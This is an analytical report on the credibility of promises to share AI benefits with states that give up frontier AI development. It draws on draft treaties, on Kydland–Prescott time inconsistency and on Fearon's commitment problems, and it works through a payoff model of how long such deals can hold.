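# The credibility of AI benefits promised to states that give up frontier AI

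## What states would give up and what they are promised

Several plans for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on an exchange between states. Some states would close their programmes for building the most capable AI systems, or promise never to open one. In return, whoever carries on the work would give them money, use of the systems, products derived from them, or a say in how the work proceeds. These plans are so far only proposals, and they differ on who would carry on, how much the other states would have to stop, and what those states would receive.

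A renouncing state is one that stops developing frontier AI or agrees never to start. The supplier is whoever controls the benefits afterwards, which could be an international laboratory, the country that hosts it, or a leading AI power.

### What there is to renounce

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the programmes that build them. A developer trains such a system by running an enormous calculation that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, until the system does well at its tasks. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer. Most users have no copy and instead send requests to machines that the developer controls, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another.

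A bargain about frontier AI is largely a bargain about chips. Training and running a frontier model both take specialised chips, and training takes thousands of them. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few firms can make such hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced fabrication.

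A paper by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, contains a full draft treaty that sets out, article by article, what stopping would involve.

Parties would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the present frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this limit by mid-2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could begin only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing. Further training of older models would have to stay below 10²³ FLOP, so that a state could not keep improving a large model it already had.

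Under the draft, owners would generally keep their chips and use them under supervision rather than surrender them. Within 120 days, each party would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and enter it in a register, which the party would update at least every 90 days. Chips would have to be switched off if inspectors could not tell what they were doing, and a state that broke the rules might have to hand its chips over.

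Limits on research are the third concession, and the least familiar in arms control. The draft restricts work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on designing or fabricating better AI chips. It leaves applied work in medicine, materials or climate modelling unrestricted. Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas and punish those who break the rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers. This may be the greatest sacrifice for a country with a serious AI industry, because a research community that has moved on is harder to bring back than chips that have sat idle.

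### Three versions of the offer

In one version, a single international laboratory does the frontier work. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes such a laboratory. The plan aims to address the risk of human extinction for at least 20 years through coordination, without one country imposing a solution on the rest. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a more detailed design. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models his project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran early communications satellites, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI".

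Members of this project would train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with its approval and under its oversight. The limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so a member could keep a considerable AI industry and still be in compliance. Members would invest in the project and receive profits in proportion, along with influence over its decisions (the United States would hold a majority of the votes) and the right to buy frontier chips. A country that stays out can still be "in good standing" if it verifiably keeps below the limit and does not attack members. The draft treaty offers such a country:

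- a fraction of the profits;
- the ability to buy API access to models that the project has chosen to open up;
- trade in new products developed by AI;
- a commitment that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil;
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources.

Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade, and the project decides who is in good standing. Forethought's summary of the plan promises non-members "cheap" access, but the treaty text promises only that they can purchase access to models the project picks.

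MIRI's draft offers a different bargain because nobody would continue developing frontier AI, so there would be no new frontier models to share. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades. Parties could keep running existing AI on supervised chips. There would be a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties and of refusal for sales to outsiders. Scher and colleagues add that security and access to AI infrastructure could persuade reluctant states to join, with economic sanctions if those inducements fail.

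States are mostly promised permission to use what they already have. The article on testing new models gives parties no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it, so a country without a strong model of its own would depend on openly released weights and whatever foreign companies chose to sell it. Still, such permission may be more credible than a promise of future deliveries.

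In the last version, a leading state offers other states benefits in return for restraint, which requires no new laboratory or worldwide treaty. The United States, for example, could offer a rival or an ally money, monitored use of its best models, or military protection if that government halts its most dangerous AI work, refrains from stealing model weights, or tightens its export controls. The Marshall Plan, through which Washington helped rebuild Western Europe and gained allies and markets, is a precedent for generosity out of self-interest. It is a weaker precedent for this bargain, because Marshall aid was not given in return for giving up a strategic technology.

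### The benefits on the list

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as any effort to "support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic gains or wider benefits to society. The definition doesn't require the recipient to give anything in return. The report describes two altruistic motives for sharing, which are economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination, the ability of a country to shape the AI it relies on. The third motive is geopolitical and includes tying access to a state's compliance with safety rules. Offering benefits to states that give up frontier AI fits this third motive. It is hard to reconcile with self-determination, because a country that exchanges its own programme for access to another's becomes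 more dependent.

GovAI's report distinguishes three routes by which benefits can travel: sharing the resources that go into AI, sharing access to the systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. Across the various plans the actual goods on offer are roughly these:

- Money, as cash transfers, part of AI companies' profits or tax revenue, equity, or payments from a global fund.
- Model access, anywhere from a consumer application, through a monitored API, to a copy of the weights. The supplier can also offer an older model, a slower one, or one limited to a single field.
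- Computing power, either chips delivered to the recipient's territory or time on the supplier's machines, perhaps limited to running existing models.
- Finished products such as medicines, diagnostic tools, energy technology, or defences against cyberattack and biological weapons.
- Scientific results, which a country with good laboratories and factories could turn into products of its own.
- Seats in decisions: a hand in designing safety tests, places for scientists in joint research, or a vote on whether to release a model.

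Two of the problems that Dennis and colleagues raise for benefit sharing are worse when the recipient has given something up in return. The first is that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. They note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries. A government that closed its programme in exchange for that kind of access could have bought the access and kept the programme. The second is that a powerful state can use the benefits to coerce a weaker one into policies against its interest.

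### Benefits and power

Everything on that list can make a recipient richer or safer, but only some of it changes the recipient's power relative to the supplier. People discussing these bargains therefore distinguish benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing, in a narrower sense than GovAI's, means giving another state something that leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged. Power-sharing means giving it something that shifts the balance, such as unmonitored use of the best models, the model weights, offensive military technology, or a veto over deployment.

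The distinction matters because some states would give up much more than others. A state that is giving up little may settle for medicines and cheap model access. A state asked to close a programme it expects to need for its future security has reason to refuse any quantity of such goods, since the rival supplying them could become too powerful to challenge. China is the usual example. If China stopped while the United States continued, it might want something it could use to protect itself, which is what Washington would be most reluctant to hand over.

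The line between benefits and power is blurry. Money is usually treated as a mere benefit, but a very large, irrevocable payment would let the recipient build up an army or an industry. Chips that can only run existing models serve an economy, but without that restriction they can also train new models. A seat on an advisory group gives a state little power, but a right to be consulted gives it more, and a right to block decisions gives it more still. What counts as power also depends on the recipient, since model weights are of limited use to a country without the chips to run them.

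### Who is renouncing

"Give up frontier AI" means very different things to different governments.

A state with a programme at or near the frontier gives up things it already has, including trained staff, data centres, companies and a position in the race. Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier AI states in January 2025, and mentioned companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates that might join them. These countries lose the most by stopping, but their stopping also benefits other countries the most.

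Other states control an essential input without having a leading model. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea and Japan are also important to the chip supply chain. These states would give up a programme of their own and the freedom to decide whom to supply. In recognition of their position, Forethought's plan makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members alongside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it off the founding list to improve the odds that China will take part, although it could join later. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, Taiwan would declare itself bound without being a party, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan could therefore have less formal say than New Zealand, even though it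 supplies perhaps the most important input.

Most countries have neither a frontier programme nor a vital factory. They would give up a future option, a loss that is easy to overlook. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", capable countries outside the leading pair, could build advanced AI together, keep their sovereignty and gain more influence over global rules. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as similar joint ventures. It is uncertain whether such a consortium could catch up. But a country that signs away the right to try also loses the ability to threaten to do so, and MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that could persuade the United States to negotiate.

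These countries may also have the least choice about joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts from an agreement signed by the NATO members and China, who are expected to pressure all other countries to join. A small state under that pressure might have to accept the terms, with benefits offered as a consolation rather than negotiated in exchange.

### What happens first

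States would have to give up frontier AI early. MIRI's draft gives parties 120 days to register and consolidate their chips, and its ban on large training runs has no phase-in period. Under the Intelsat plan, a country must stay below the training limit from the start to be in good standing.

Use of existing models, chip purchases, cash and a promise of protection can start just as early. The larger benefits cannot, because they do not exist yet. A laboratory has no AGI profits to distribute until it has built AGI and found customers, and the "newly valuable resources" in MacAskill's treaty will become valuable only if the technology makes them so. The treaty's terms are also interim. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner, so the parties might settle the final division after the project had succeeded.

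A halt would further lengthen the wait for promised benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals to limit AI development would eventually lift the limits, because permanent ones would forgo much of what the technology could offer. Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting restrictions may include a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human aims, and a globally monitored development project. A government that stopped training in the first year might wait decades for that project to produce anything. By then its researchers would have retired or changed fields, and the supplier, having received the concession long before, would be deciding whether to keep its promise.

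## Why a sincere promise may be broken later

A supplier may fully intend to deliver the promised benefits when it signs an agreement and still find, ten years later, that stopping would suit it better. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even if the supplier's goals stay the same and nothing unexpected occurs, because once the renouncing state has closed its programme, the supplier has what it wanted and gains nothing further by delivering the benefits.

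### Time inconsistency in economics

Kydland and Prescott (1977) introduced the idea in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, while studying how governments set taxes and control inflation. They call a policy consistent if, in each period, the government picks whatever is best given what people have already done, and will keep choosing in this way. They show that a government following such a policy will generally do worse, by its own standards, than one that can bind itself in advance. In their inflation example, it ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

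The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which accompanied their Nobel prize, explains the logic with a two-period model. In the first period, people decide how much to save or what wages to agree on, based on the policy they expect in the second. A government that can commit to its second-period policy in advance will consider how that policy affects those decisions. A government that cannot commit chooses its policy after those decisions have been made, and by then it is right to ignore the effect. In Kydland and Prescott's algebra, the two ways of choosing differ by a term containing ∂X₁/∂π₂, the effect of second-period policy (π₂) on first-period behaviour (x₁). But people can predict that a government that cannot commit will ignore this effect, so they do not believe its announcement.

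Their example of patents is close to the AI bargain. Once an inventor has spent the money and the product exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. If a government reasoned like this every time, nobody would expect a patent to last, and fewer people would invent things. A renouncing state is like the inventor because it gives up frontier AI at the start and must then wait for its reward from someone who already has what they wanted.

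Threats can be time-inconsistent too. Suppose a government would rather nobody lived on a certain flood plain, and announces that it will never build dams there. People build houses anyway, because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing. This matters for the AI bargain because a renouncing state may need to threaten to restart its programme, and the supplier will ask whether it would carry out the threat.

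Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to make rules hard to change. They suggest, for instance, that Congress could set monetary and tax rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this line of research. Such measures work inside a country, where a legislature or court can hold officials to the rule, but no comparable body has authority over two sovereign states.

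### Other reasons why payments stop

A supplier that never meant to deliver the promised benefits is acting in bad faith, and good intelligence about its plans might expose this. Intelligence would not help with time inconsistency, because the supplier does intend to keep its promise when it makes it. Kydland and Prescott write that the trouble with discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, contrasts their result with the unsurprising complaints of people who live under a greedy despot. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government wants exactly what its citizens want but still cannot make them believe its promises.

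A supplier and a renouncing state have conflicting interests, so a broken promise between them is less paradoxical. But the theory still implies that the renouncing state can't rely on a promise just because the supplier is sincere when making it.

A supplier may also be unable to pay, perhaps because its laboratory never produced a profitable system. Insurance or a reserve fund could ease that problem. Vague wording could let a supplier hand over very little and claim to have complied. For example, Forethought's draft treaty offers compliant outsiders a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. More precise wording would make a breach obvious, but it wouldn't make the supplier more willing to pay.

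A change of government is harder to separate from time inconsistency. New leaders may dislike a promise that their predecessors would have kept, in which case the government's goals have changed as well as its circumstances. A state that gives up frontier AI has to worry about both time inconsistency and a change in goals, and it may never learn which one ended its payments.

### The same problem in business and war

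Foreign investors face a similar difficulty, which the economist Raymond Vernon named the obsolescing bargain in the 1970s. A government that wants a mine offers a foreign company low taxes to dig one. The company can take its money elsewhere until construction starts, but afterwards it cannot move the mine, and the government can raise taxes almost to the point where the company would abandon the site.

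Economists study a similar problem between firms, which they call the hold-up problem. If a parts maker builds a factory that can serve only one carmaker, the carmaker can then demand a lower price. A parts maker that expects this will build a smaller factory, one that could serve other customers, or none at all. Firms often avoid the problem by merging or by signing a contract that a court will enforce, but states have no easy equivalent of either. A state that gives up frontier AI may be in an even weaker position than the mining company. The host government still needs the company's engineers to keep the mine running, whereas a supplier of AI benefits only needs the state's AI programme to stay closed.

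In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to the settlement. He assumes that the states have no secrets from each other and that their motives never change, so any mistrust comes from the situation itself. Suppose one state is growing stronger. It would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, since that might avert an attack now. But both states know that once it is stronger, its neighbour will have to give in to larger demands. The neighbour may therefore fight while it still can, even if it does not expect an invasion, because the peace it would later have to accept is bad enough to make war now the better choice.

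In another of Fearon's cases, the concession itself shifts the balance of power, as giving up frontier AI would. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it did not trust him to stop there. Fearon thinks the Winter War, which both sides clearly wished to avoid, may have happened partly because Stalin could not commit himself to restraint.

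*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind all of Fearon's cases, and works out how much a rising state can credibly promise. Beyond what it can hand over today, the state can promise at most the total future value to be divided, minus what it will be able to secure for itself once it is strong. If the immediate transfer and the promise together are worth less than the rival could get by fighting now, bargaining breaks down, even though both sides have full information. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), a set of lecture notes, lists "time inconsistency", the economists' term for this problem, among the causes of war.

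A state that refuses to give up frontier AI would usually just keep its programme rather than fight, but war is possible. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the race for superintelligence and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### The argument against signing

The case against relying on the promise has five premises:

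1. The main benefits arrive after the state has renounced.
2. By then, the supplier gains by withholding them.
3. The renouncing state cannot punish the supplier enough to cancel that gain.
4. Nobody else will punish the supplier or force it to pay.
5. The renouncing state foresees all this before it signs.

The state therefore refuses a deal that would have benefited both sides if it had lasted. Anyone who argues that the deal can still work has to show that at least one premise is false.

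The parties could avoid the delay by trading in small steps, with a payment for each data centre closed. Powell describes later work by Fearon in which this approach succeeds. Two states bargain over territory that is also a source of military strength, and they never fight as long as each small concession shifts the military balance only slightly. Bargaining can break down if the balance shifts sharply at some point, for example when a mountain pass changes hands. An AI programme may also have such a point, since a state could close half of its data centres and still worry the supplier, but below some size the remainder would stop mattering. The state that makes the concessions in Fearon's model also does rather badly out of the peace, because at every step the other side offers it just enough to make fighting not worthwhile and keeps the rest of the gain.

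A supplier does not always gain by withholding a promised benefit. One that sells model access at a profit loses money by cutting off a customer, and one that shares a vaccine may be protecting its own population. The second premise is therefore weakest for benefits that cost the supplier little or also help it. It is much stronger for cash, and stronger still for anything that would help the recipient become a rival again.

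The renouncing state is powerless unless it can still threaten to hurt the supplier, for example by restarting its programme or cutting off a vital input. The threat must also be worth carrying out when the time comes, or it will fail like the government's threat not to build dams.

Outside enforcement would require someone able and willing to act against a leading AI power. This might be a coalition of customers, or a third party holding assets that the supplier would forfeit if it broke its promise. A court that could not make the supplier comply would not be enough.

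If the last premise is false and the state fails to see the problem, it will sign the agreement and close its programme, but the supplier still won't deliver the promised benefits. Many real governments would be somewhere in between, unsure what the supplier will do, and would have to judge how likely it is to keep its word.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how this works. Each figure is a yearly payoff, in whatever units the two sides care about.

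| Outcome | Renouncing state | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their programmes (rivalry) | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| The state renounces and the supplier pays | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| The state renounces and the supplier does not pay | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Suppose first that each side makes one choice. The state decides whether to renounce, and the supplier then decides whether to pay. Game theorists solve such a problem by starting with the last decision. If the state has renounced, the supplier gets 80 by paying and 120 by not paying, so it does not pay. The state can predict this, so it expects 0 if it renounces and 30 if it refuses, and it refuses. The outcome is rivalry, which leaves the state 10 worse off and the supplier 20 worse off than under the deal.

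The supplier would gain from being able to bind itself to its promise, because its freedom to break the promise leads the state to refuse the deal. If the state is only unsure what the supplier will do, it should sign only if it thinks the supplier is at least 75% likely to deliver, since three-quarters of the promised 40 is the 30 it would give up.

### Paying year after year

Payments might run for decades, so a single choice represents them poorly. Suppose instead that the supplier decides every year whether to pay, and that the state starts to rebuild its programme as soon as a payment fails to arrive. Rebuilding takes T years (the restart time). During those years the supplier keeps the whole 120, and afterwards the two sides return to rivalry permanently. Both sides discount future payoffs by a factor d per year, so if d is 0.9, they value a payoff next year at nine-tenths of the same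 payoff now.

Let b be the yearly payment. A supplier that always pays keeps 120 − b each year. Added up over all future years, with discounting, that is worth

(120 − b) / (1 − d).

A supplier that stops paying gets 120 a year for T years and 60 a year from then on, which is worth

[120 × (1 − d^T) + 60 × d^T] / (1 − d), or (120 − 60 × d^T) / (1 − d).

Paying is at least as good as stopping when 120 − b is no smaller than 120 − 60 × d^T. The largest payment that the supplier will keep making is therefore

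b = 60 × d^T.

The 60 is the supplier's yearly loss once rivalry returns, and d^T discounts it because it is T years away. With d at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Restart time | Largest payment that lasts | Enough for the state, which needs 30? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54.0 | Yes |
| 2 years | 48.6 | Yes |
| 3 years | 43.7 | Yes |
| 5 years | 35.4 | Yes |
| 7 years | 28.7 | No |
| 10 years | 20.9 | No |

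The state gets 30 a year from rivalry and will not accept less. The original payment of 40 fails once the restart time reaches about 3.8 years. Between that point and about 6.6 years, a deal is still possible, but the state has to accept less than 40 because it would be slower to rebuild. Beyond about 6.6 years, the largest lasting payment is below 30, so no deal holds.

Powell's limit on promises gives the same formula. There is 120 a year to divide after renunciation, and the supplier can secure the equivalent of 120 − 60 × d^T a year by breaking the deal. It can therefore credibly promise at most 60 × d^T a year.

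If the state could never rebuild, d^T and the payment would both be zero, however patient the supplier was. Fearon illustrates the point with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation cannot keep the peace between them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

### Which assumptions drive the result

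The calculation assumes that the supplier provides the benefits only because it fears a revived rival. It also assumes that the state notices at once when the benefits stop, that it loses only time by rebuilding, that the supplier cannot obstruct the work, and that the yearly payoffs never change. Most of these assumptions favor the renouncing state. The assumption about the supplier's motives works against the state, because a real supplier might also care about trade, alliances or its reputation.

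The longest restart time at which a deal can hold depends heavily on patience. It rises from 6.6 years to about 13.5 with a discount factor of 0.95, and drops to 3.1 with a factor of 0.8. A government that thinks only as far as the next election may be even less patient than a factor of 0.8 implies.

The size of the supplier's potential loss matters as much. If the supplier lost 40 a year from renewed rivalry instead of 60, the longest restart time at which a deal would hold would be about 2.7 years. If it lost 30 or less, no deal would hold for any state that needed time to rebuild. A 50% chance that the supplier could stop the state from rebuilding would have the same effect, because it would cut the supplier's expected loss from 60 to 30.

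The least realistic assumption may be that any shortfall, however small, leads to permanent rivalry. Consider a state with a restart time of five years that has been receiving 35 a year. The supplier cuts the payment to 20 and offers to keep it there. If the state rebuilds, it will get nothing for five years and 30 a year after that, which is worth the same to it as a steady 17.7 a year. It therefore does better to accept the cut if it believes the new offer. Its threat to restart over any breach was itself time-inconsistent, and a supplier that realises this can keep reducing the payment without ever stopping it. The state can resist only by treating the first cut as proof that more will follow, or by making the decision to restart hard to reverse.

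### When the supplier grows stronger or changes its mind

The payoffs in the example never change, but advanced AI might change them a great deal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss two ways this could undermine a promise. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since a frightened adversary might attack first. Much of their reasoning also applies to a supplier that promises to pay benefits.

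A reassurance has to hold in a future where the United States might have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. How the United States acts today, while other countries can still constrain it, is weak evidence of how it would act then. Penalties also become less effective, because a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. In their formal model, the threat of a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as what that government would gain from domination.

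Patell and Guest expect that breaking a promise would still harm a state's reputation, but they think the harm is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself. Voters may not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country profits. Other governments usually hold a state to its word through their future dealings with it, but these dealings matter less to a state that no longer needs the other governments.

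A sacrifice at the outset also proves little about how a state will act later. An aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to make a sacrifice that keeps its adversaries quiet until it is strong. In the same way, a supplier that planned to stop providing benefits later would offer a renouncing state a large initial transfer. The transfer would still be well worth having, since the supplier might find it hard to take back.

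In the worked example, a power shift would change how much the supplier fears a restarted programme. Suppose the supplier uses its years without a rival to pull so far ahead that renewed rivalry would leave it with 90 a year instead of 60. It would then lose only 30 a year if the programme restarted, so it would not keep making any payment large enough to satisfy the renouncing state.

The supplier's growth could also help the renouncing state. If the supplier becomes vastly richer and the payment stays fixed, keeping the promise will cost it almost nothing relative to its wealth, and even a mild concern for its reputation might be enough to keep it paying. This is less reassuring for a state that has negotiated a share of the supplier's income, because the cost of that share grows with the income.

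The type shift problem is that the supplier's goals may change. New officials take over, and even the same leaders may want more as more comes within their reach. In Patell and Guest's models, a state's "type" is how much it wants to exploit its advantage, and standard theories of signalling assume that this never changes. If a restrained government might turn aggressive, an adversary will refrain from attacking only if it thinks the chance of that is at most c/V, where c is what the adversary would lose in a preventive war and V is what it would lose if the United States exploited its advantage. An adversary that considers domination ten times as bad as war would tolerate a chance of up to one in ten.

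Suppose that, in the repeated game with a restart time of five years, each year after the first brings a 5 percent chance that a new government takes over in the supplier's country and stops paying, whatever the consequences. The renouncing state then needs about 35.5 a year, up from 30, to make up for the risk of five years with nothing. The most that the supplier's present government will keep paying is still 35.4. The deal therefore narrowly fails, although the present government would have kept paying the 30 a year that the state would have accepted without this risk.

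## What leverage remains and which benefits can be switched off

In the worked example, no deal lasted once the renouncing state needed more than about six and a half years to rebuild its programme. Nobody has measured how long rebuilding takes, because no government has closed a frontier AI programme and later reopened it. The nearest evidence comes from countries trying to build their first programme. They need the same people, chips and money, but lack the experience that some renouncing states would have.

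### What sets the restart time

Skilled staff may be the hardest input to recover. Meta had plenty of chips and data but still seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative attributes partly to a shortage of leading researchers. In its blueprint, the Initiative is hopeful that governments could bring such researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Once states have given up frontier AI, bringing them home would probably be harder than that figure suggests. If a single laboratory continues frontier work, ambitious researchers will want to move there, and if everyone halts, they will go into other work and their skills will become outdated.

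A state's supply of chips depends on the terms of the deal. A state that keeps its chips under inspection, as in MIRI's draft treaty, could restart with its old hardware, but one that has handed its chips over would have to buy more. Few countries have many. The blueprint's figures for October 2025 give the United States the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000, and the other six G7 countries a combined 79,000. New capacity is also slow to arrive. The European Union announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025, and according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it opened the tender for its largest AI data centres only on 30 July 2026.

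Returning to frontier AI also becomes more expensive as other developers advance. The Oxford Martin blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the hardware for it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A state that stopped in 2025 and tried to return three years later would therefore pay about thirteen times as much for a single run. A whole programme would cost far more. For a group of allied middle powers starting in mid-2026, a rough estimate is $500 billion over four years and three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with perhaps another $100 billion for every six months of delay. Under a worldwide halt, the frontier would stop advancing, so a state that restarted would have less catching up to do.

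A plausible guess is that a state with a recent programme, idle chips and most of its old staff could return to frontier AI within one or two years if nobody obstructed it. A mid-sized country without a programme would probably need at least four years, slightly longer than the original payment in the worked example would last.

But the supplier might well obstruct the restart. Washington can refuse licences for Nvidia's chips, and this power extends even to projects like Japan's Noetra, which is developing Japanese models for robots and factories with money from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to train these models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Developers also depend heavily on AI coding agents, and the best of these were American in mid-2026, so a supplier could withhold chips and coding agents at the same time.

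### Open-weight models as a fallback

A state cut off from the supplier's models could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download. In mid-2026 these trailed the best closed models by roughly four months. The gap depends on the measure used. In late 2025 the Oxford Martin blueprint gave a lag of three months on certain capabilities and more than six months for released models in general.

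A state can keep using a model it has downloaded, since nobody can recall it. The supplier would fear the state training a better one, but the download does not provide the staff and machines needed to do that. A four-month lag therefore does not mean that the state could restart in four months.

Open models reduce what a state loses by holding out. In the worked example, a state with a five-year restart time got nothing while it rebuilt, so it did better to let its payment be cut to 20. If open models brought it 15 a year during that time, rebuilding would be worth about 23.9 a year, and the state could refuse the cut.

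Open models may not last as a fallback. Some of the best are Chinese, and China would stop producing new ones if it gave up frontier AI. The Oxford Martin blueprint also expects security agencies to press companies not to publish models that approach dangerous capabilities. Licences further limit use by states that respect them. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, rules out most military uses.

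### Leverage that does not need a frontier programme

Some states could hurt the supplier without training any models, by withholding goods that its industry buys. Brookings lists what the American technology industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea: lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, other semiconductor materials, and memory, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it from idling. South Korea is a leader in HBM.

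Withholding some of these goods would take time to hurt. If ASML stopped selling lithography machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they had until they needed parts or servicing. An HBM embargo would probably work faster, because new AI processors need HBM. Washington could retaliate, and Brookings expects it to use chip licences, conditions on cloud services, security relationships and tariffs. American rules can already block sales of some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology, but they cannot force a Dutch company to sell a machine.

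Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their place in the supply chain as leverage, because doing so would invite confrontation. That seems right for a country that still has something to lose, but a country has less reason to hold back once the supplier has stopped delivering the benefits.

It is less clear how long the supplier would keep needing these goods. It has strong reasons to develop its own sources, and better AI may help it do so. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens to a weaker party as a stronger one stops needing it. The parties in the model are humanity and AI, so it applies to states only by analogy. However, Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it.

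The two sides divide one unit of resources. The stronger side cares only about its own output, and without the weaker side's contribution it can produce a fraction θ of what it could produce with it. The weaker side needs a share x to be as well off as it was before AI. If x is also enough to keep up the weaker side's contribution, some division benefits both sides only when

θ < 1 − x.

If the weaker side needs a fifth of the resources, the stronger side must depend on it for more than a fifth of its output. When the stronger side no longer depends on it (θ = 1), the weaker side can keep its fifth only if it could destroy more than a fifth of the stronger side's potential output. Because this threshold is a proportion, the same amount of damage gives the weaker side less leverage as the stronger side grows. A chokepoint is therefore likely to be most useful in the early years of an agreement,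 when the supplier has few large benefits to withhold.

Minerals have a similar weakness as a source of leverage. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths. It began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, and shortages soon interrupted production at some foreign car factories. But the restrictions also gave other countries a reason to invest in their own mines and refineries.

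A large market gives a state some influence over companies. Brookings acknowledges that access to European customers has changed how big American technology firms behave, but it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". A state could also host the supplier's data centres in return for a promise that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host state. The host could then physically reach some of the supplier's machines, and the supplier would have a reason to lobby its own government on the host's behalf, though that government could still overrule the supplier.

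With or without an AI programme, a nuclear-armed state can deter the supplier from invading, but it cannot plausibly threaten nuclear war over a late payment. If advanced AI made the supplier safe from nuclear attack, the state would lose its protection against invasion as well.

States with little leverage of their own could act together rather than seek the protection of one superpower. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that such protection does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. A bloc can bargain with AI companies over things both sides want, such as trust and the stability of shared computer systems.

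But the supplier can discourage states from joining such a bloc. The United States leads Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, stating that members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter is undated and may never be sent. Individual members of the bloc may also prefer a separate deal with Washington, particularly those already close to it.

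### How quickly each benefit can stop

A state needs less leverage to protect a benefit that the supplier cannot take back. The table lists the benefits roughly in order, from easiest to hardest to stop.

| Benefit | How the supplier can stop it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model access | Block the account, within minutes or hours | Past answers and whatever it made with them |
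| Remotely lockable chips | Lock them, or refuse to renew their permission to run | Hardware that may no longer work |
| Yearly payments | Miss the next due date | Everything already paid |
| Delivered model weights | No recall, but it can withhold updates and new chips | A working model that slowly becomes outdated |
| Cash already transferred | Freeze it, if it sits in a bank the supplier can reach | The money, or what the money bought |
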